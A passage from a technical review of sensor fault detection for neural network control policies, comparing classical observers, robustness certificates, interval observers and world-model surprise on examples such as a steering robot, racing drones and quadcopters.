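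However, the gravity check can't detect a bias in the yaw gyroscope on level ground, because turning about a vertical axis doesn't change the direction of gravity. In Ziegler and colleagues' simulations, a yaw gyroscope error of 0.3 radians per second prevented the robot from walking as commanded in all 16 runs. To catch this bias, a monitor would need another check, such as comparing the gyroscope reading with the turn rate implied by the leg joints while the feet are planted.

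The parity method assumes that a fixed matrix C turns the state into readings. Camera images don't fit this assumption, because the brightness of a pixel depends on what is in front of the camera, how far away it is and how the light falls on it.

Racing drones with state estimators get around this with hand-designed software that finds the corners of a gate in the image, calculates the drone's position from them and passes that position to a Kalman filter. The filter can then compute an innovation for it, as for any other measurement. According to Verraest and colleagues, this requires an accurate map of the track, rectangular gates of known size and precise camera calibration. Their policy needs an approximate map but doesn't use the hand-designed position measurement, so it also lacks the innovation computed from that measurement.

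Some checks on images remain. If a moving robot's camera keeps delivering exactly the same image, the camera has probably frozen. Another check compares how far the image shifts when the camera rotates with the shift expected from the gyroscope readings. But if the camera is also moving sideways, the shift depends on the distance to each object, which may be unknown.

Small camera faults can be hard to find even with a good model. The SkyDreamer policy receives 64 by 64 pixel images with a focal length of 25 pixels, so tilting the camera by one degree moves the centre of the image by less than half a pixel. A tilted camera acts like a sensor with a constant bias, and Verraest and colleagues trained the policy on a range of mounting angles so that it could handle the tilt. On their largest track, one of six flights crashed. According to a separate calibration before the flight, that drone's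 camera angles were outside the training range, which the team considers the likely cause.

### State information in the policy's memory

A *recurrent* policy carries a list of numbers, called its *hidden state*, from one step to the next and updates it with each new observation. An observer does the same with its state estimate, so a hidden state might contain an estimate that a monitor could use.

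A recurrent network's hidden states contain information about the plant. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts and Bolland (2022) trained recurrent networks to predict future reward. As training progressed, the hidden states carried more information about the variables that mattered for control and less about the others.

Researchers often measure such information with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the hidden-state numbers, fitted to match a chosen variable as closely as possible. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) fitted such probes for a simulated drone that avoids other aircraft in a 20-metre square. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.80 to 0.86 for the drone's own position and 0.72 for the distance to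 the nearest aircraft.

A score of 0.80 still leaves a typical error of 0.45 standard deviations. If the drone's positions were spread evenly over the square, these scores would mean position errors of 2.2 to 2.6 metres. Aircraft in the simulation collide at 0.3 metres. The policy's inputs include the distances to the square's edges, so a monitor would do better to read the position from those.

A policy may also have no reason to remember the whole state. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that its memory needs to carry only what the best action depends on. The robot's steering formula is an example, because it can be written as

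command = 4 × [target − (heading + turn rate)]

A memory that kept only the sum of heading and turn rate would be enough to choose the right command. But a monitor can't predict the compass reading from the sum alone, because a sum of 1.0 could mean a heading of 1.0 radians on a stationary robot or a heading of 0.5 radians on a robot turning at 0.5 radians per second.

In practice, the networks that Leeftink and colleagues trained kept more than this. On a small nonlinear system, linear probes explained 81 to 96 percent of the variation in the true state, depending on the type of network. They also showed that for a linear plant with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, a policy's hidden state can be the Kalman estimate multiplied by a fixed matrix. An engineer who knew that matrix could recover the estimate and calculate innovations. The covariance S would still be missing, because the best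 action here doesn't depend on how uncertain the estimate is.

### Why a decoded state is not a calibrated estimate

An estimate is *calibrated* if its errors are as large as its stated uncertainty implies. A Kalman filter with a correct model produces calibrated estimates, so a threshold of three standard deviations has a known false-alarm rate. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, a review of 203 papers, that a recurrent state is not automatically a calibrated belief about the true state.

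Adding an uncertainty output doesn't guarantee calibration either. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) compares an ordinary recurrent policy with one that also tracks a mean and an uncertainty. In a toy task, each policy guessed a hidden value of +1 or −1 from noisy readings. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.02 for both policies at noise levels used in training, and about 0.16 for both when the noise exceeded that range. A sensor fault can also take a policy outside its training conditions, which is when reliable uncertainty estimates are most important for monitoring.

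The probe can become less accurate in unfamiliar conditions. Conrad and colleagues let another controller take over the drone for a second or two, then returned control to the policy. Probes fitted to normal flights were less accurate afterwards. They caution that the network may have kept the information but encoded it differently. On the robot, if the decoded heading disagreed with the compass, either the compass or the probe could be wrong.

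A hidden state can also absorb a fault. The network computes it from the same readings, so a heading decoded from it may follow a biased compass, as a Kalman estimate does. An engineer can calculate how quickly the Kalman estimate follows the bias from the gain K, but has to inject faults to measure this for the network.

SkyDreamer shows that engineers can train a network to reveal the state. During training, Verraest and colleagues used the simulator's true state to teach a decoder to read the network's hidden state. In simulated flights, the decoded position was typically off by 10 to 15 centimetres and the decoded velocity by about 0.5 metres per second. On a real drone with a failing battery, the decoded maximum motor speed tracked a drop of about 30 percent, to well below the training range.

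Other decoded quantities were less reliable. Estimates of some motor properties drifted during simulated flights of 2,000 steps, or 22 seconds, probably because the training sequences were at most 256 steps long. A monitor could mistake this drift for a drifting sensor. The team also had to abort a real flight because the decoded position never crossed the line that marked a gate as passed, and they moved the line by 15 centimetres.

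### What a per-step certificate leaves out

Another approach is to prove that the policy tolerates wrong readings, rather than to detect them. A *per-step certificate* proves that if an observation is wrong by no more than ε, the action stays the same or changes by no more than a stated amount. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) gives such certificates for policies that score a fixed list of actions and choose the one with the highest score. The certificate holds if the chosen action keeps the highest score for every observation within ε of the one received, a set called the *ball* of radius ε.

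The robot's steering formula has a simple certificate that a compass error of up to 0.05 radians changes the commanded acceleration by at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 radians per second squared.

If a sensor drifts at rate r, its reading leaves the certified ball of radius ε after ε/r seconds. With ε = 0.05 radians and a drift of 0.001 radians per second, the certificate stops applying after 50 seconds. A stuck compass can be wrong by up to half a turn. If it freezes while the robot is turning at 0.5 radians per second, its reading leaves the ball in a tenth of a second.

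A fault can also do harm while staying inside the ball. A constant compass bias of 0.05 radians puts a robot moving at 1 metre per second about 3 metres off its line after 60 seconds. The certificate is valid at every step, but it only compares the actions for a correct and an incorrect reading in the same true state. It doesn't account for how small differences in action add up.

A stronger certificate, which guarantees exactly the same action at every step, would rule out this harm. But a policy that holds a heading by choosing between "left" and "right" has to switch between them somewhere. A robot that stays on course spends most of its time near that switching point, where a small compass error changes the action, so no such certificate can hold there.

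According to the 2020 paper, a proof about the total reward must cover every action the policy might take at steps without a certificate. With two possible actions at each of 50 steps, or one second of driving, there are about 10¹⁵ sequences to check.

### Certificates for whole runs

Newer certificates cover a whole run. *CROP* (2021) and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) give lower bounds on a policy's expected total reward when its observations are wrong. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends such bounds to a measure that penalises variable results. All three add random noise to the policy's observations. If this noise is large enough compared with the error, the distributions of observations with and without the error overlap so much that the average result can't differ greatly.

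These bounds limit the total error over the run, which makes lasting faults expensive. One common measure is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, so a constant bias b over T steps uses up b√T. For the robot's bias of 0.05 radians, 60 seconds at 50 readings a second gives

0.05 × √3,000 ≈ 2.7

Li and colleagues tested error budgets below 1 on a simulated lunar lander, using added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. A budget of 1 would cover the robot's bias for only 8 seconds. With the same noise, a budget of 2.7 leaves almost no overlap, so the bound would guarantee almost nothing about the reward. Even a moderate overlap would require adding noise of about 1.4 radians, or 80 degrees, to every compass reading.

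Li and colleagues also assume that the error occurs only at the start of the run. They argue that an early error affects everything that follows, and cite work by Kumar and colleagues showing that a worst-case attack can be reduced to this case. Their result bounds an average over many runs of the noisy policy, so an individual run can still end in a crash.

A *reachability proof* can cover every run. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the basic calculation. Software starts with a set of possible states and calculates a second set that is certain to contain every state the plant could reach one step later. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the plant is safe for the period covered.

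*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses a related method that works backwards from the unsafe states. Its guarantee covers every pattern of estimation error within a fixed bound, including a constant bias or a drift that stays inside it. If the robot's compass error can't exceed 0.05 radians, such a proof would allow for the robot being about 3 metres off its line after a minute. It could rule out a collision with a wall 5 metres to the side, but not with one 2 metres away.

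*Closing the Loop* (2026) lists what the proof needs: a model of the plant's motion, the possible starting states, the allowed disturbances, a time limit and the unsafe states. Lin and colleagues also assume that the controller receives a state estimate equal to the true state plus a bounded error. They leave more general treatments of cameras and other sensors to future work. An engineer with such a plant model could often use it to build an observer as well.

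Lin and colleagues point out that the error bound can always be made large enough to cover the errors that occur, but that this makes the result more cautious. For a stuck compass, the bound would have to be half a turn, and the proof would have to allow for the robot driving in any direction. With a smaller bound, the guarantee depends on the compass error staying within it, and the proof includes no check of this during operation. A separate monitor could detect some faults, but not a constant compass bias present when the robot was switched on.

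## Can classical checks be placed in front of a neural policy?

Classical fault detection can supply part of the missing check from outside the network, with software that sits between the sensors and the policy. At each time step, the software:

1. compares the new readings with one another and with recent actions, using a voter, parity relations or a filter;
2. passes the readings to the policy if they agree, or passes on a filter's estimates in their place;
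3. replaces any reading it has isolated as faulty with a value calculated from the other sensors;
4. records the action that the plant carried out, for the next comparison.

The software needs the action the robot executed, which can differ from the one the policy commanded, but it doesn't need the policy's weights or memory. If the policy commands 10 radians per second squared and the robot's motors can deliver only 3, a prediction based on 10 will make a healthy gyroscope look faulty. The kinematic check between compass and gyroscope avoids this problem because it doesn't use the action.

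### Correcting the input to an unchanged policy

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone with this layout. The drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in April 2025. A Kalman filter estimates its state, and a small neural network turns the estimate into motor commands 500 times a second. Hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g, and the wrong readings corrupted the estimate and caused crashes. The team added a check that compares the accelerometer's reading with the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone. When the two differ by more than a threshold, the filter uses the prediction instead of the reading and gives the camera more weight.

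One of the team's policies completed two of four flights without this check and three of three with it. Seven flights are weak evidence, because a drone that crashes on half its flights would still complete three in a row one time in eight. But the corrected filter also reconstructed the drone's path correctly from the logs of the earlier crashes.

Some checks on images need no model of the plant. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tests policies on simulated manipulation tasks in which something changes partway through. In one experiment, software checked each camera image for heavy noise and blacked-out patches, then smoothed the noise and filled the patches before passing the image to an unchanged policy. This raised the policy's success rate on corrupted images from 41 to 48 percent over 300 cases. With the software, the policy succeeded in 33 cases it had previously failed, but failed in 12 where it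 had succeeded. Its success rate was still 19 percentage points lower than without the corruption. These faults were also easy to detect, and the same check would have missed a slightly tilted camera.

### An interval observer for a neural controller

Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*, designed an early monitor specifically for neural controllers. It is an *interval observer*, which calculates an upper and a lower bound for each state variable instead of a single estimate. The idea is easiest to follow on the robot. Suppose that noise never exceeds three standard deviations, which is 0.03 radians for the compass and 0.06 radians per second for the gyroscope. The bounds on the heading are then

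upper(k + 1) = (1 − K) × upper(k) + K × [c(k) + 0.03] + Δt × [g(k) + 0.06]

lower(k + 1) = (1 − K) × lower(k) + K × [c(k) − 0.03] + Δt × [g(k) − 0.06]

If the true heading starts between the bounds and the sensors are healthy, it stays between them. This requires 1 − K to be nonnegative, because a negative factor would swap the bounds. With K = 0.2, the gap between the bounds settles at 0.072 radians. The monitor raises an alarm if the next compass reading is more than 0.03 radians below the lower bound or above the upper bound.

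Lan and colleagues apply the same principle to a plant with several states and some nonlinear terms. At each step, their observer:

1. takes the current bounds on the state and works out which readings the network could receive;
2. calculates the smallest and largest command the network could give for any of those readings;
3. bounds the nonlinear terms in the plant's equations, such as air drag;
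4. combines these with the latest measurement and the assumed limits on noise and disturbances to get the next bounds on the state;
5. converts those into bounds on the next readings.

A reading outside its bounds indicates a sensor fault. A command outside the bounds from step 2 shows that something is wrong, but the cause could be a faulty sensor or actuator.

Step 2 is the hardest. Passing bounds through the network one layer at a time gives a range that is too wide, because it ignores the links between neurons. Lan and colleagues instead solve an optimisation problem with a binary variable for whether each hidden neuron is active. This gives the exact range, but the problem can become much harder as the network grows.

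The guarantee requires the engineer to know the plant's equations, the network's weights, bounds on the starting state, and limits on the noise and disturbances. The sensors must make the state observable, and the network must be *feedforward*, meaning it has no memory.

Lan and colleagues tested the checks on a simulated cruise control that follows another car. The network had four layers, with ten neurons in each hidden layer, and the optimisation took an average of 6 milliseconds in each 100-millisecond step. They added an error to the position that the lead car reported, swinging between +5 and −5 metres every ten seconds. The check on the command missed this error, because a neural network can give almost the same command for quite different readings. The check on the distance between the cars caught it, and also caught an error of up to 1 metre per second in the reported speed.

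These faults were easy to detect. The simulated noise in the measured distance never exceeded a millimetre, and the test included no constant bias, steady drift or frozen sensor. The robot's version would miss a slow compass drift, because its bounds follow the readings as a Kalman filter's estimate does.

A monitor that records the executed action can skip step 2 when predicting the readings. Using the recorded action in step 4 gives narrower bounds and also works for policies with memory or unknown weights. The monitor then needs the network's output bounds only to check the command itself.

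Later work has concentrated on narrowing the bounds. *Distributed Adaptive Neural Interval Observers for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026) adds a learned correction for the unknown part of the plant's motion. After a short settling period, the correction made the bounds more than ten times narrower, which allows lower thresholds for sensor faults. Less work has addressed how to respond to an alarm. Lan and colleagues left this to future work, and so did *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks* (2024), which describes a related observer for steering a vehicle.

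### An estimate differs from a reading

A policy trained on raw readings may behave differently when it receives estimates. The robot's compass has noise of 0.01 radians that changes at every sample. The Kalman filter's heading estimate has an error of only about 0.002 radians, but each error lasts roughly half a second.

Replacing a neural policy's sensor readings with an observer's estimates sometimes does no harm. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) did this with a simple observer and noisy readings for a learned fluid-flow controller, without retraining the controller. The average control cost was 74.9, compared with 71.9 for a similar network trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method, which was within the 10 percent margin set in advance. The observer gave each reading a weight of 0.1 and its own prediction a weight of 0.9. This removes noise, but without an alarm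 it offers little protection against a biased sensor, because the observer can absorb the bias into its estimate.

An estimator can also introduce slow errors. Shehata (2026), in *From Festival Video to the Stage*, trained a humanoid robot to perform a Japanese festival dance. The policy had learned with position errors that averaged zero, but the real robot's position estimate drifted. The policy followed the drift, so the robot moved sideways and fell. After further training with simulated drift, the robot danced for 22 seconds on a hard floor without support. With the previous version of the policy, it had completed the routine only on a foam mat with someone steadying it. Because the floor and other conditions differed, the trials don't show how much of the improvement came from the training.

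Bahnam and colleagues had a similar problem. Their policies completed about 90 percent of simulated flights, but some of the real crashes came from errors in the camera-based estimate that the simulator did not accurately reproduce.

Replacing a failed sensor changes the input more. Suppose the software has isolated a faulty gyroscope and has to calculate the turn rate from the compass:

- Subtracting consecutive compass readings gives a noise of 0.7 radians per second, 35 times the gyroscope's.
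- Fitting a straight line to the last second of readings cuts the noise to 0.005, but the result describes the turn rate half a second ago. With the steering formula, this lag makes the robot swing about its target in growing arcs.
- Fitting a line to the last half second gives a noise of 0.013 and a lag of a quarter of a second. The robot then stays stable.

A neural policy might tolerate more or less lag than the formula. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists noise and delays among the real-world effects that can make a policy trained in simulation perform worse. An engineer therefore has to test the policy with each substitute, or train it in a simulator that includes the same filter and substitutes. Another option is to give the policy an estimate of the fault as an extra input. In one spacecraft design that Lu and colleagues review, software estimates how much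 a reaction wheel has weakened and passes the result to the learned controller. Most such designs deal with actuators rather than sensors.

### Delays, false alarms and poor models

The policy acts on wrong readings until the alarm, and can be affected by them afterward. If the policy receives the last second of readings, it will still use some bad ones for up to a second after the software starts replacing the sensor's readings, unless the software also corrects the stored ones. If the policy has a hidden state, the software can restore a copy of that state saved before the fault and rerun the network on the corrected readings, provided that it can access the hidden state and has a rough estimate of when the fault began.

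A false alarm makes the software remove a healthy sensor. *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection* (2024), which studies a defence that restarts the controller after an alarm, treats false alarms as extra attacks because they have the same effect on performance. At one false alarm an hour, a robot that permanently switched off a sensor after each alarm would soon have none left. Restoring a sensor once its readings agree with the others would help, but a frozen compass agrees with the gyroscope whenever the robot drives straight, so it could be restored while still faulty.

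Ground contact is another difficulty. Shehata's robot fell on foam floors, which its training simulation did not include. A monitor that used the simulation's contact model to predict the robot's motion would probably give false alarms on foam. Flexible parts can cause errors even in kinematic checks. The camera on Bahnam and colleagues' drone sat on a flexible mount, and its angle often changed after a crash or repair. Between flights, the team adjusted the assumed angle until the predicted gate outlines matched the recorded images.

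*Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) argues against separate diagnosis altogether, on the grounds that each type of fault needs its own signature and combinations of faults quickly become too numerous for a lookup table. This is a serious problem for isolation but less so for detection, because an interval observer can detect an impossible reading without a list of faults. Diagnosis can also work without a model of the plant, as in the input repair by Ziegler and colleagues, which models the policy instead.

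### What detection can promise

A monitor divides possible faults into those it will detect within a known time and those it may miss. For the robot's compass–gyroscope check, suppose the threshold is 4.5 standard deviations. A fault that shifts the residual by exactly that much has only an even chance of crossing the threshold on a given sample. Adding a margin of 3 standard deviations raises the chance to 99.9 percent. The smallest gyroscope bias that the check reliably catches is therefore

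1-second window: 7.5 × 0.0144 / 1 ≈ 0.11 radians per second

10-second window: 7.5 × 0.0167 / 10 ≈ 0.013 radians per second

A slightly smaller bias will probably trigger an alarm eventually, because noise has many chances to push it over the threshold, but this isn't guaranteed. If the robot runs both checks, the policy must therefore tolerate biases below 0.013 indefinitely and larger ones until the alarm goes off.

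With the steering formula, a gyroscope bias of b eventually puts the robot b radians off course. At a speed of 1 metre per second, the consequences are:

| Gyroscope bias (rad/s) | Time until reliable detection | Distance off course |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | No guaranteed time | 0.7 m after a minute, 7 m after ten minutes |
| 0.02 | 6 s | At most 0.13 m at the alarm |
| 0.1 | 1.3 s | At most 0.13 m at the alarm |
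| 0.5 | 0.2 s | At most 0.11 m at the alarm |

The detected biases all do about the same limited harm, because a bias that steers the robot off course faster also triggers the alarm sooner. Over a long run, the small, undetected bias does the most damage. If the noise is still independent over 100 seconds, a window of that length would lower the detection limit to about 0.0024 radians per second, or 0.14 metres off course per minute.

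Model errors raise these limits. If the compass sits on a mast that can twist by 0.05 radians within the window, the designer must raise the threshold by 0.05 to avoid false alarms. The fault must then be another 0.05 larger, because the twist can also hide it. The smallest reliably detected bias rises to 0.21 radians per second for the one-second window and 0.023 for the ten-second one.

The figures also assume a healthy compass. An alarm from this check doesn't show which sensor is faulty, so the safest response for a robot with only one of each sensor is to stop.

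### Proving that the whole system is safe

A safety guarantee for the monitor and policy together has three parts. The robot must stay safe for the whole run under every fault the monitor may miss. Under every fault the monitor detects, it must stay safe until the alarm. After the alarm, it must stay safe with the substitute reading, starting from whatever state the fault has left it in.

A per-step certificate establishes none of these, because it leaves out how small changes in the action add up across steps. The proof has to follow the plant's motion and include the monitor's response time.

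Escudero, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets*, show how to do this for undetected faults in a linear system. Ignoring noise, an observer's residual is its prediction error plus the fault, so

fault = residual − prediction error

As long as there is no alarm, the residual is within the threshold. Rewriting the fault in terms of the residual in the equations for the plant, controller and observer therefore replaces an unknown fault with an input of limited size. Escudero and colleagues then calculate an ellipsoid that contains every state the system can reach without an alarm. For a neural policy, the engineer would need a reachability method that can also handle the network.

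The ellipsoid is finite only if the remaining healthy sensors keep the prediction error bounded. If only the robot's gyroscope can fail, the compass keeps the error bounded. If the compass can fail, the heading error can grow without limit while the residual stays small. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives the same warning for systems in general and considers only those in which the error stays bounded.

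A limit on how long a system stays safe may still be useful when safety can't be guaranteed permanently. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) calculates this time for a system under a bias that its detector misses. A steady compass drift of 0.012 radians per second could go undetected by the robot's ten-second check and turn the robot by 0.25 radians in about 20 seconds. If 0.25 radians is the largest acceptable error, the robot needs an outside heading reference at least every 20 seconds.

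With enough sensors, a controller can guard against faults without waiting for an alarm. In *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2024) list the groups of sensors that might fail and, for each group, run a Kalman filter that ignores it. They also train a neural network as a *barrier function*, which is positive in a safe region and zero at its edge. The controller looks for an action that keeps the robot inside that region according to every filter, with a margin for estimation error. If no such action exists, it uses further filters, each ignoring two groups, to help decide which estimates to discard.

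Zhang and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe throughout the run with probability at least 1 − ε, where the designer chooses ε. In case studies of obstacle avoidance and spacecraft docking, an ordinary neural barrier function failed under sensor faults and theirs did not. Their controller calculates the action by optimisation, but an engineer could use the same constraints to adjust the action of an end-to-end policy. The proof requires that the list of possible faults is complete, that a safe action exists, and that the plant remains detectable after the loss of any two sensor groups. Detectable means that any error in the part of the state the remaining sensors can't determine decays on its own. An error in the robot's heading doesn't decay, so the proof can't cover compass faults on a robot with only one compass.

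## Can a learned model of the world supply the missing prediction?

An end-to-end policy doesn't predict its next reading, but a second network can. A *world model* is a learned network that predicts the next observation, or an internal code for it, from past observations and actions. Some reinforcement-learning systems already contain one so that the policy can train with fewer trials on the real plant. Engineers usually discard the world model after training. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, propose keeping it and using its prediction errors to monitor the policy.

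### Surprise in place of the innovation

DreamerV3, a widely studied design, carries a memory h and an internal code z from one step to the next. With a for the action and x for the observation, it repeats the three steps of an observer in a slightly different order:

1. Predict: update the memory to h(t) = f(h(t − 1), z(t − 1), a(t − 1)), then compute the *prior* p(z | h), a probability distribution over the next code.
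2. Correct: take in the new observation and compute the *posterior* p(z | h, x).
3. Compare: measure how far the observation moved the posterior from the prior.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Researchers call the result *surprise*:

surprise = KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)]

For a Kalman filter that measures a single state directly, surprise and the innovation are closely linked. The prior is a Gaussian with variance P. The correction moves its mean by Kν and shrinks its variance to (1 − K)P. Putting these into the formula for the KL divergence gives

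surprise = ½ × [Kq − K − ln(1 − K)]

where q is the normalised innovation squared. With the robot's gain of 0.04, surprise is about 0.0004 + 0.02q, so it is simply q on another scale. A healthy compass reading averages 0.02, and a jump of 0.1 radians raises that to about 1.9.

### What the learned version lacks

A Kalman filter also calculates how large q should be. Gammelli and colleagues recommend tracking a moving average of q for each sensor to detect slow degradation, which works because q has a known distribution when the model is correct. Surprise in a neural network has no known distribution to compare against. DreamerV3's training ignores any divergence below 1, so surprise can settle anywhere up to about that level when the sensors are healthy. An engineer has to measure the normal level, with no guarantee that it will stay the same.

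Even a network built to imitate a Kalman filter may give no measure of its uncertainty. *Unscented KalmanNet* (2026) notes that KalmanNet, an earlier learned filter, estimates the state but provides no covariance. A filter that does provide one can still be unreliable. In the paper's tests, a conventional filter with a wrong model gave a covariance far too small for its actual errors.

The second gap is observability. An engineer can calculate from the matrices A and C which constant biases will vanish from the innovations. There is no equivalent calculation for a world model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that the physical content of its internal representation may not be directly visible. The engineer can only inject faults and see which ones raise the surprise.

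A world model's memory can absorb a slow fault, just as a Kalman estimate does. In the robot's filter, a compass drift of 0.001 radians per second raises the average surprise by only 0.25%.

### Choosing the least surprising sensors

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use surprise to decide which sensors a policy should rely on. At each step, their software:

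1. encodes each sensor's reading on its own, with the others blanked out, and computes the surprise;
2. ranks the sensors from most to least surprising;
3. blanks them out one after another in that order and recomputes the surprise each time;
4. gives the policy the internal code that had the lowest surprise.

With seven sensors, the shortcut takes at most 14 calculations, compared with 127 for a full search of every combination. In tests, it usually performed about as well as the full search. Blank inputs are surprising in themselves, so the team trained the world model with random sets of sensors blanked out, always leaving at least one sensor unblanked.

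The tests used two simulators. In Safety Gymnasium, robots with three camera views had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. In CARLA, a car had to handle a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road, using inputs that included a camera, a lidar and several overhead maps. As more of the car's sensors failed, up to five at once, an unprotected agent's score often fell to around zero or below. The score of the agent that selected sensors by surprise fell much less. That agent also generally beat one that was trained with masked inputs but couldn't choose which to mask. An agent trained on images with random noise did about as well when the fault was that same noise, but worse on most other faults.

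The faults were mainly random noise, occlusion, glare, colour fringing, flickering brightness and latency, and at least one sensor was always unaffected. Some of the overhead maps come directly from the simulator and show the road and surrounding vehicles, so one healthy map could give the car much of the information it needed. None of the tests used a constant bias or a slow drift. The latency test came closest to a stuck sensor because it repeated old images for several steps, and scores fell almost steadily as the lag increased.

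Stuck and drifting sensors will probably be harder for this method. If the robot's compass freezes while the robot stands still, the compass's innovations become smaller than normal, so a rule that picks the least surprising sensor would favour the frozen one. The rule also favours sensors that carry little information. CARLA's collision detector, for example, reads "no collision" almost all the time, so its surprise should usually be low. The software has an option to keep certain sensors in use, which would help with the preference for uninformative sensors but not with the preference for frozen ones.

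Drift is a problem because every combination of sensors shares one memory. Each filter in the F100's bank had its own state, so one filter was always unaffected by the faulty sensor. Suppose the robot has two compasses and one shared heading estimate, and one compass has slowly drifted to 0.1 radians too high. The estimate has followed their average, so it is 0.05 radians too high and equally far from both readings. Noise then determines which compass the rule selects. Once the rule selects the faulty one, the estimate moves towards that compass's reading and the healthy compass looks more and more surprising.

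### Rejecting the observation altogether

When an agent has only one sensor and cannot switch to another, Zollicoffer and colleagues have it ignore a bad image and continue on the world model's predictions until an acceptable image arrives. The agent then realigns its memory with the new image. The software rejects an image when the model's reconstruction of it is more than five standard deviations worse than normal. In CARLA's four-lane task, this method gave the highest scores for every type of noise they tested.

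In this rejection test, the model reconstructs the image with its memory emptied, so the test measures whether the image looks like the training images. Unlike surprise, it doesn't measure whether the model expected that image next, so a camera frozen on a clear view of the road would pass every time.

The team also tried rejecting images with high surprise. With three quarters of the images corrupted, the average score was 242 for random noise and 72 for flickering brightness, with wide variation between runs. With a separate classifier trained to recognise random noise, the score was 572 for that noise, but −466 for flickering and −578 for glare. A detector trained on one fault can therefore be worse than a general one when a different fault occurs.

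How long predictions can replace readings depends on how fast their errors grow. Raghavan and Singh (2026), in *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, studied a simulated wheeled robot with biased odometry that corrected its position whenever it detected landmarks. Using odometry alone, the robot strayed about 1.05 metres from its path, compared with 0.21 metres with a Kalman filter. A recurrent network that corrected the filter's estimate reduced this to 0.16 metres, but the same type of network reduced the error only to 0.69 metres when it corrected odometry alone. Combining a filter with a network in this way also keeps the filter's innovations and covariance available for fault detection.

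Training the combined system on longer landmark outages cut its error from 1.72 to 1.06 metres when several sensing problems occurred together, but the benefit was inconsistent when outages were the only problem. Raghavan and Singh also ranked the estimators by how well they predicted two seconds ahead without landmarks. In 18 of 24 conditions, the best predictor was not the one that steered the robot best. Accurate prediction without landmarks is therefore weak evidence that a world model will work well in a control loop.

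### A broomstick or a broken sensor?

Domberg and Schildbach trained a DreamerV3 agent to fly a 600-gram quadcopter around the corners of a one-metre square. At every step, the world model predicted the next 16 observations, and the software later compared these predictions with the drone's measurements. When someone hit the drone with a broomstick, the prediction error rose sharply, then returned to its earlier level once the drone regained its balance.

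The drone's sensors were working correctly. The error rose because the drone had actually moved in an unexpected way, so ignoring the readings would have been the wrong response. Domberg and Schildbach state that their method detects abnormal situations but can't interpret them. In other simulated tests, stronger gravity and a changed gear ratio in a robot arm also raised the error.

The arm test shows how hard it can be to set a threshold. In a single run, the error reached about 1.5 while the healthy arm was picking up a ball, was about 0.4 while the arm held the ball in place, and rose to about 1.0 after the gear ratio changed. A fixed threshold low enough to detect the fault would have given a false alarm during the pickup.

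A shove and a gyroscope bias can produce the same first gyroscope reading on the robot, but only the bias shifts the compass–gyroscope residual. A world model may have learned the relation behind that residual, but its surprise is a single number that also depends on the robot's predicted response to commands, so it doesn't show whether the relation or the predicted response was violated. Domberg and Schildbach found that a change in one part of a machine mainly affected the errors of closely related variables, so monitoring variables separately could recover some of this information.

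*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) avoids a hand-set threshold by comparing two divergences inside the model. The method raises an alarm when adding the new image to the memory changes the code more than expected from how well the image alone predicts that code. The false-positive rate was at most 1 percent in the video games and simulated robots tested. But the alarm responded to both noisy images and altered friction, so it doesn't separate sensor faults from changes in the plant.

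Healthy but unfamiliar situations can also trigger it. One agent had always walked through a door from left to right, so the model flagged the view from the other side as new. Training the agent from both sides raised detection accuracy from 49 to 91 percent in that test. A policy that repeats the same efficient route gives its world model little data about other normal situations.

### Looking for the direction of a fault

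Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, bring the classical idea of a fault signature to a world model. Their method, ACTUS, looks for faults that change how a robot carries out commands, such as a rotated axis or a weakened motor. It differentiates the world model to find the direction J in which each fault would move the predicted code. It also measures the covariance Σ of the prediction errors r in healthy runs. For one type of fault, the test is

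Λ = (Σₜ JᵀΣ⁻¹r)² / (κ × Σₜ JᵀΣ⁻¹J)

where Σₜ means a sum over time steps and κ allows for model errors that are correlated. This is Willsky's d²/a test with a signature taken from a neural network. With K types of fault, Λ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with K degrees of freedom when the robot is healthy, which restores much of the calibration that surprise lacks.

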